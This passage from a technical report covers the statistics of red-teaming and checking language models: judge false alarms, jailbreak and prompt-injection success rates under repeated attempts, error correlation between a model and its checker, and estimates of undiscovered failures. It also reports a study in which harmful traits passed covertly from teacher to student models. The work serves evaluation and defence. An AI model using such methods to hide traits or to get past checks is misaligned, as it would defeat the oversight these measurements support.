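|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| Second judge, equally accurate, with independent errors | 45 | 4 | 92% |
| Second judge that repeats half the false alarms | 45 | 100 | 31% |
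| Second judge no better than a coin flip | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| People who are right 95% of the time | 45 | 10 | 82% |

The coin-flip judge discards half of the real failures without raising the proportion of real failures among the replies it keeps. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* performed almost as poorly. They also often made the same mistakes. When three of the four judges misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy fell well below its usual level, in one case to 17%. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

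Panels of judges call for caution because a majority vote removes many of the mistakes that one judge makes by chance, but few of those that all the judges share. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, had three judge models vote on every apparent success.

Human review is more dependable and, at this scale, practical. At five minutes each, reading 247 reports takes about 21 hours, compared with more than 800 for all 10,000 replies. But reviewers who read only the reports won't see the two or three failures that the judge missed, and a random sample of a few hundred unflagged replies probably wouldn't include them either. A better test of the judge is to mix some known failures into the replies it grades and count how many it catches.

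### Why success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report, on average, when each request gets one attempt:

reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of true failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose two targets both fail half the time (*α* = 0.50). If the judge has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first target's replies, the measured success rate is 60%. If it has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second's, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both targets, so readers given only that figure could not tell that its errors account for the entire 14-point gap.

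The number of attempts can matter more still. An attack success rate usually counts a goal as reached if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt, about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% using the best of 392 replies to each request, while its rival scored 31% using a single reply. They also sent the 160 requests from the earlier comparison to Llama 2 7B, an open model, without any jailbreak. With the randomness turned up and 50 tries per request, they got at least one apparent success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% with about the same number of tries, though under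 a slightly different judge.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request led an attack based on a fictional story by 64% to 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and gave the story attack five replies instead of one, the story attack led by 66% to 16%.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a target never fails and a judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies at random. With 100 attempts per goal, the judge will flag at least one reply on about 87% of the goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores highest. In one comparison, this attack would have ranked strongest without a correction for false alarms, but it ranked weakest after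 the correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

The formula for *K* attempts also assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is seldom true. Suppose two targets each fail on 1% of single attempts. If every goal on the first target has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts at each goal will reach about 60% of them. If one goal in a hundred on the second target always succeeds and the rest never do, 90 attempts will still reach only 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to fall between these two cases. Without the extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every case had been equally easy, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, but more than a fifth of the cases were still unbroken after 200.

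Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to allow for this. They treat each goal's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *A*(*n*) is the success rate with *n* attempts, the rate with a larger number *N* is approximately

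*A*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *A*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

The exponent *a* comes from the data, and is smaller when more of the goals are almost impossible to reach. If 100 attempts reach half the goals and *a* is 0.4, 1,000 attempts should reach about 80%. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This would let an organisation estimate what a persistent attacker could do without running every attempt. The estimate holds only for the same attacker, target, judge and type of goal.

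### What finding nothing shows

A test that finds no failures puts a limit on how common they are. If a target fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 attempts without a failure mean the rate is probably below 0.1%. In a service with a million similar conversations a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 daily failures.

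The calculation assumes the judge misses nothing and the attempts are independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 100 tries at each of 30 goals. If the result depends mostly on the goal, the tester has only about 30 independent observations, and attempts might succeed on up to 10% of other goals.

Most importantly, the upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of input tested. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at prompt injection, which suggests a failure rate below about 1.5%. In the graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that, for all six models tested, results from single messages did not predict results from longer conversations.

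New attacks can also succeed against a model that resisted earlier ones, as happened with Muse Spark 1.3. In another case, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The upgrade resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, but the success rate rose dramatically when the testers developed new attacks specifically for it.

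## How far two separately trained models fail independently

When a production model and its checker make the same mistake, their answers match, so nobody investigates. The number of errors missed this way depends on how accurate each model is and how much their errors overlap.

### The joint error rate

Suppose a production model is wrong on a share *p*₁ of questions and its checker on a share *p*₂. By a standard formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of language models, both are wrong on a share

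*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap due to *r*, the error correlation. To calculate *r*, a tester scores each model 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right, then takes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. If the errors are independent, *r* is zero.

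If a production model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 questions and a checker is wrong on 15% of them, the production model makes 1,000 errors. The checker exposes the error on each of those 1,000 questions that it answers correctly.

| Error correlation | Questions both get wrong | Production model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 257 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 364 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 471 | 53% |
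| 0.5 | 686 | 31% |
| 0.79 | 1,000 | 0% |

The last row shows the highest correlation possible at these error rates. The checker gets every question wrong that the production model gets wrong, plus 500 that the production model gets right.

A more accurate checker can make up for a higher correlation between the two models' errors. Lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves 364 shared errors, while keeping it at 0.3 and cutting the checker's error rate from 15% to 10% leaves 370. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose an inaccurate checker just because it comes from an unfamiliar developer.

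### Why separate work produces shared errors

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes some of its uses. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways had a pair of programs that turned the signals red if they disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to test programs by comparing their outputs and assuming that any output they agreed on was correct. These uses all relied on separately written programs rarely failing together.

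Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they often would. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail on an input *x*. Two programs picked at random then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

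E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case.

Two separately trained models can make correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each model fails on 55% of the hard questions and 5% of the rest, so it is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 1% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 3.25%, an error correlation of 0.25, even though neither model has influenced the other. When one model fails, the question is more likely to be hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Some error correlation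 is therefore normal and is not in itself evidence that one developer copied the other.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the two models in the example found different tenths of the questions hard, they would both be wrong on only 0.75% of questions, less often than if they failed independently.

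Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming such a negative correlation in a real application. They still expected different methods to help somewhat, since two methods will seldom make exactly the same inputs hard. They also warned that using a very different method could make a pair of programs less reliable overall if that method produced much less reliable programs.

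Training a challenger separately therefore gives only the differences that happen to arise. An organisation that wants more variation can look for a model whose developer used different data, a different mix of languages or a different training method. It still has to measure the result, because the theory doesn't predict how much any of these will help.

### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

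Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

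About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Some students, for example, missed one of the two cases in which an angle shows that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment.

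Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs taking a majority vote were on average ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

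Changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. One geometric mistake accounted for much of this overlap. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

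Voting helped here too. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program produced more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting could do little about the shared geometric mistake, because when two programs in a group make that mistake, the group returns the wrong answer.

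Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and had groups of the remaining solutions vote. With five solutions voting, the share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

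Mixing models therefore helped, but it got less than halfway to independence. The choice of model mattered far more than the programming language or prompt style. If an organisation runs two copies of one model with different prompts, the second copy probably won't catch many of the first one's mistakes.

### Shared mistakes in language models

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so their errors can be compared more closely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

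In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, both models got 471 questions wrong. If 60% of those wrong answers were identical, 283 errors would go unnoticed, and comparing the answers would expose 72% of the production model's errors instead of 53%. There would be no gain on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

Assuming random choice underestimates how often independent models would agree when both are wrong, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong.

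More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8.

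Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. If *c* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

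Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of the overlap in errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger part of the apparent errors of very accurate models. Neither result shows how much of the overlap comes from mistakes in the key.

In the coding experiment, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The two least similar models were gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two of the weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were among the most similar. The disagreement may come from the task, the choice of models or the measure, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. The experiment also included only 12 models. It would be unwise to assume that a stronger challenger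 will be either more or less independent.

For a checker, the most relevant measurement is how often both models accept something false. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

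So little changed because about half of the shared errors came from the first term in the formula for joint errors, the overlap due to chance, which a lower correlation doesn't affect. Some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were also less accurate. Even excluding those models, choosing a different family reduced the rate of shared errors by at most about one percentage point. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an organisation would gain far more by measuring several candidates than by picking one for its family.

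These averages come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Only the developer can use probes on a closed model, but the models' written answers had a similar error correlation after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. With the probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors on average, below the 53% in the example above.

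Two models can also accept many of the same false claims. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted in their answers were false. On simple factual statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72", the figure was below 3%.

An organisation can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test shows that both models accepted at least 6% of the false claims. It can't detect the other four cases, where the models were consistently wrong. The result is therefore a minimum, which will be low for models that seldom contradict themselves.

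### Where the dependence comes from

Some shared failures occur only because the questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Models can also pick up the same mistakes from common training data, a common ancestor model or each other.

Overlap in training data is the hardest kind to avoid. Developers rarely publish a full list of the data they used, so outsiders have to judge the overlap from the models' behaviour.

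It is easier to tell that two models share an ancestor when their developers disclose it. Many open models are further-trained versions of another open model and keep much of what the original learned. Kim and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models and a related version that can process images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A company that builds its closed product on an open model should not use another descendant of that model to check the product.

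Names and press releases don't always show that two models are related. The most surprising pair on HELM was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Before adopting a challenger, a team can easily check for this kind of overlap by comparing the two models' wrong answers on a few thousand public questions.

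A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The student model learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and may also learn to refuse the same kinds of requests. This is a particular concern for open challengers, because makers of closed models have accused the companies behind several leading open models of copying closed ones.

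In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained its base model on such outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. Moonshot makes Kimi, the model that Dreadnode's red-teaming agent used as attacker and judge.

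Whoever is right in these disputes, copying can be unintentional, as DeepSeek's explanation implies. Text written by popular closed models is now widespread on the web, so a new open model may learn from them even if its developer never queries them. An organisation choosing a checker can't tell from the developers' statements whether one model learned from the other, but it can measure how often the two make the same mistakes.

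A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with suspicious associations. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

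That last result is reassuring for most pairings of an open challenger with a closed model, because the two usually have different base models. It matters more when a company's product and its challenger are built on the same open model. Reading the training data would not reveal the shared trait.

Fixing the errors that a checker exposes can make the checker less useful over time. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the checker exposes 529 of the production model's 1,000 errors. If the developer fixes all 529 and nothing else changes, both models get the remaining 471 wrong, so the checker exposes none of them. The loss should be smaller in practice because new questions will bring new errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies the same trade-off for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions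 less diverse. An organisation could replace its checker occasionally or add a second one with different weaknesses.

### What a checker and an attacker need

A checker can't catch errors that it shares with the production model. If both models wrongly classify a drug as safe in pregnancy, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, however many times the organisation repeats the comparison. A checker's usefulness therefore depends on low error correlation as well as accuracy.

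A shared blind spot matters less when the model is used as an attacker. A model that would itself obey an instruction hidden in an email can still write such an email, and the attack can still succeed against a target with the same weakness. The attacker misses a weakness only if it almost never writes inputs that expose that weakness.

An attacker may even benefit from resembling its target. If it processes text as the target does, it has a better chance of producing wording that affects the target, and an attack found on one model sometimes works on another. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to attack a chatbot that was also Gopher and found thousands of failures, though a second copy of Gopher would have been poor at checking the first one's facts.

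This advantage is limited because a close relative of the target may generate the same kinds of input that the developer has already tested, particularly if the developer used a similar model to write its own tests. A less similar attacker might succeed less often overall but still find new failures. An organisation with enough money could run both and compare the distinct failures they find.

When the challenger is an attacker, the judge is the model that must not share the target's blind spots. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice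 versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

Kim and colleagues saw a related bias when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. The extreme case is a target that judges itself, and NVIDIA's best attacker trained against Gemma 3 while Gemma 3 graded its own replies. The judge's similarity to the target should matter less when the judge applies a precise written rule, such as whether the reply contains a particular customer's address.

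Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

A tester can be independent of the developer even if their models make the same errors, and the reverse is also possible. A hospital that buys a chatbot and tests it with a downloaded model has no financial reason to hide what it finds. But if the downloaded model was trained on the chatbot's outputs, it may share many of the chatbot's mistakes and so miss them. A developer's internal team could train a checker on carefully chosen data so that its errors correlate only weakly with the chatbot's, but the team's managers would have a strong reason to delay an embarrassing report.

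Bank regulators' demand for effective challenge is mostly about how the organisation is set up, and meeting it does not make the two models' errors less alike. An organisation that wants to rely on a challenger has to consider both its own set-up and how similar the errors are. It may need one model as an attacker, chosen for the variety of real failures it finds, and another as a checker, chosen for its accuracy and for sharing few errors with the production model.

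### Estimating what two red teams missed

Overlap is a problem in a checker, but when two red teams search the same system, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many failures the system has in total. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks.

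Suppose one team finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures there are, then its 30 findings imply a total of about 100. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain undiscovered. With only 12 shared findings, chance strongly affects this estimate, and the true total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

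The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. The second assumption is as doubtful here as it was for Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose a system has 20 obvious failures, each of which a team has a 75% chance of finding, and 200 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. Each team would find about 25 failures and the two would share about 12, so the calculation would give an estimate of 53 failures when the true total is 220.

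The error has the same source as the extra joint failures in their theory. If θ is the chance that a team finds a particular failure, the estimate comes out at roughly the true total multiplied by

(E[θ])² / ((E[θ])² + Var(θ))

The more the failures vary in how hard they are to find, the further the estimate falls below the true number. Two attackers trained from the same open model are likely to lower it further, because they will tend to find the same easy failures. With such attackers, it is safer to read the estimate of 100 as "at least 100".

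Teams that specialise can produce the opposite error. If one team concentrates on prompt injection and the other on harmful requests, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered failures. The teams should therefore have the same target, the same goals and similar access, and should not see each other's findings until both have finished.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same failure. If staff match findings by their wording and recognise only six of the 12 shared ones, the estimate doubles to 200. Before comparing the lists, staff should therefore confirm the findings are real and group duplicates by the fix they need.

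The overlap between two teams' lists of failures, however large, can't reveal a type of failure that neither team was able to find. Two teams that write only in English could produce almost identical lists and still not know how the system behaves in Swahili.

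## Finding errors by comparing the two models' answers

Checking a model by comparing its answers with another model's is a form of differential testing, which software engineers have long used on programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

### From compilers to language models

McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. A generator wrote test programs at random, so nobody knew in advance what each one should output. The system ran every program through several compilers and kept the programs whose results differed. This used a lot of computer time but saved human effort. With millions of tests, even a tiny share of differences produced a steady supply of bugs.

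Some differences were not bugs, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler. When results differed, the system reran the program with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. The system also ignored crashes in the comparison compilers, because fixing those was not the aim. Developers still resented the reports, and a typical reply was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman thought the method worked best on software with few known errors and was pointless if the developers would not use the results.

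*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, including ones for self-driving cars. It compared the answers of several networks built for the same job, so people didn't have to label the right answers. The software also searched for inputs that made the networks disagree, and on average found an error within a second on a laptop. But the search used the networks' internal workings, which a customer of a closed model cannot see.

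A simpler check, which needs only one model, is to ask it the same question several times and distrust its answers if they vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), one model answers that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. A second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime, so comparing the two answers exposes the error.

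### Comparing answers in free text

The organisation begins by choosing questions, either from real conversations or from a generator. The realism of the questions matters. McKeeman's generator started with random characters, which rarely got past a compiler's outermost layer, and moved on to programs that resembled real code. When a customer reported a bug, testers could turn it into a family of similar tests, and a chatbot's operator can do the same with a complaint about a wrong answer.

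Both models need the same instructions and documents. A checker without the shop's returns policy will disagree with the production model about refunds even when neither model has made an error.

Next, software has to decide which answers mean the same thing, since two correct replies seldom use the same words. One method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. Another uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another (entailment). *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on trivia questions. Entailment detected errors somewhat better for all five models tested.

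The software then ranks the disagreements so that reviewers see the most suspicious first. A judge or person settles each case by checking a policy, a reference work or a calculation. The reviewer should not assume that the production model is the one at fault. If the question has several acceptable answers, the reviewer can discard the case, much as McKeeman discarded programs that broke the rules of C.

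### What it costs to review 1,000 questions

Take the earlier pair of models, with an error correlation of 0.3, and give them 1,000 questions. The production model is wrong on 100, the checker on 150, and both on 47. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 47, the questions divide as follows:

- Both right: 797
- Only the production model wrong: 53
- Only the checker wrong: 103
- Both wrong, with different answers: 19
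- Both wrong, with the same answer: 28

The models disagree on 175 questions (53 + 103 + 19), and the production model is wrong on 72 of them, or 41%. At five minutes per question, reviewing them takes about 15 hours, or 12 minutes for each error found. Reading answers at random would take 50 minutes per error.

The checker's accuracy makes a big difference to these figures. The table keeps everything else the same.

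| Checker's error rate | Disagreements | Production errors revealed | Share of disagreements that reveal one | Review time per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 111 | 85 | 77% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 141 | 78 | 55% | 9 minutes |
| 15% | 175 | 72 | 41% | 12 minutes |
| 30% | 286 | 57 | 20% | 25 minutes |

The weakest checker disagrees with the production model most often but finds the fewest of its errors. Disagreements also reveal few errors when the production model is very good, because it makes few. If it were wrong on only 1% of 1,000 questions and the checker on 15%, then even with independent errors, about 158 disagreements would reveal only nine of the production model's mistakes.

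Imperfect matching adds to the reviewers' work. In the original example, the two models give the same answer to 825 questions. If the software wrongly treated 4% of those pairs as different, reviewers would get another 33 cases, nearly all of them false alarms.

The organisation can reduce false alarms by reporting a disagreement only when the checker is confident, for example when it gives the same answer several times in a row. Suppose the checker with the 30% error rate is confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The number of reported disagreements then falls from 286 to about 100, and 32 of those reveal an error. Review time falls from 25 minutes per error to 16, but the organisation misses 25 errors that it would otherwise have found.

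### Surprise as a warning sign

A checker can also assess an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the target's answer, and measure how surprising it finds the answer. If the answer has *T* tokens and the checker gives token *t* a probability *p*ₜ after reading everything before it, the surprise is

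exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ)

If the checker assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to an answer's three tokens, the answer scores about 1.2. If the last probability is instead 0.01, because the checker gave a different date a higher probability, the score rises to about 5.2. The calculation requires the checker's probabilities but only the text of the target's answer, so it suits an open checker and a closed target.

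Gorbett and Jana compared this score with other warning signs, using seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), TriviaQA (trivia, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the average detection score, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. The averages cover pairs in which the checker's accuracy exceeded the target's by more than five percentage points.

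| Warning sign | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's uncertainty about its own words | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Variation among ten answers from the target | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Checker's surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Checker's uncertainty while reading the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Checker's opinion when asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
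| Checker's own answer is different | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Surprise was clearly better than the target's own uncertainty at finding errors on the multiple-choice questions, but not on trivia. Disagreement between the two models' answers worked better than surprise on all four tests, and much better in mathematics. Asking the checker whether the target was right was barely better than guessing on three of the four. It seems better to have the checker answer the question itself than to have it grade the target's answer.

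Gorbett and Jana favour surprise mainly because it takes little compute, since the checker reads the answer once and writes nothing. That matters to a company that screens every reply as it goes out. It matters less for a standing challenger, because running a small model costs little compared with five minutes of a reviewer's time. An organisation could use disagreement to select the cases and surprise to sort them.

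For a yes-or-no signal such as disagreement, the detection score is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it does not flag. The checker in the 1,000-question example flags 72% of the wrong answers and does not flag 89% of the right ones, which gives a score of 0.80. This is close to the measured scores for trivia, so the example is fairly realistic for trivia questions.

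### Weaker checkers and closed targets

Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker that was less accurate overall than its target. The closest cases they tested had mixed results. On MMLU, the size of the checker's accuracy lead made no clear difference, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.90 when checking an OLMo model of the same size. On TriviaQA, checkers with larger leads did better. When Qwen led Mistral by only one percentage point, measuring how unlikely Mistral's answers were under Qwen scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while measuring Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

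Hamidieh and colleagues provide more evidence on weak checkers. They had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from ten tasks, with each model taking a turn as the target. Their measure of what the other models add is

(average similarity among the target's own answers) − (average similarity between the target's answers and the others')

If the target repeats the same answer every time, the first term is 1. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that answer, the result is 0.6, a sign that the target may be confidently wrong. Adding this result to the variation in the target's own answers raised the average detection score on every task. The biggest gain, from 0.58 to 0.73, came on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

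Asking the target the same question repeatedly was less effective at detecting errors than comparing answers from different models. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from the target alone gave detection scores between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the target model. Using one answer from each of five models gave scores between 0.84 and 0.93.

But weak checkers could also make error detection worse. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was right 69% of the time and the other four models between 35% and 61%. Comparing Llama's answers only with each other gave a detection score of 0.73, and including the other models' answers reduced it to 0.63. On trivia, the smaller models still helped to check a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) also found that a checker weaker than its target could improve detection. A weak checker is therefore worth trying, but the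 organisation should first test it on questions with known answers.

To save money, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when the target's answers vary moderately. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips confident errors, where a second model is most useful. In the 5% of cases where the targets were most consistent, the other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. If the budget allows, it is safer to check some of the consistent answers too.

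There is little evidence on closed targets. Hamidieh and colleagues tested two closed models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using other models' answers raised the detection score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The SimpleQA answers came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, so the test may have compared the two closed models with each other rather than with an open model.

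### Errors that comparison can find

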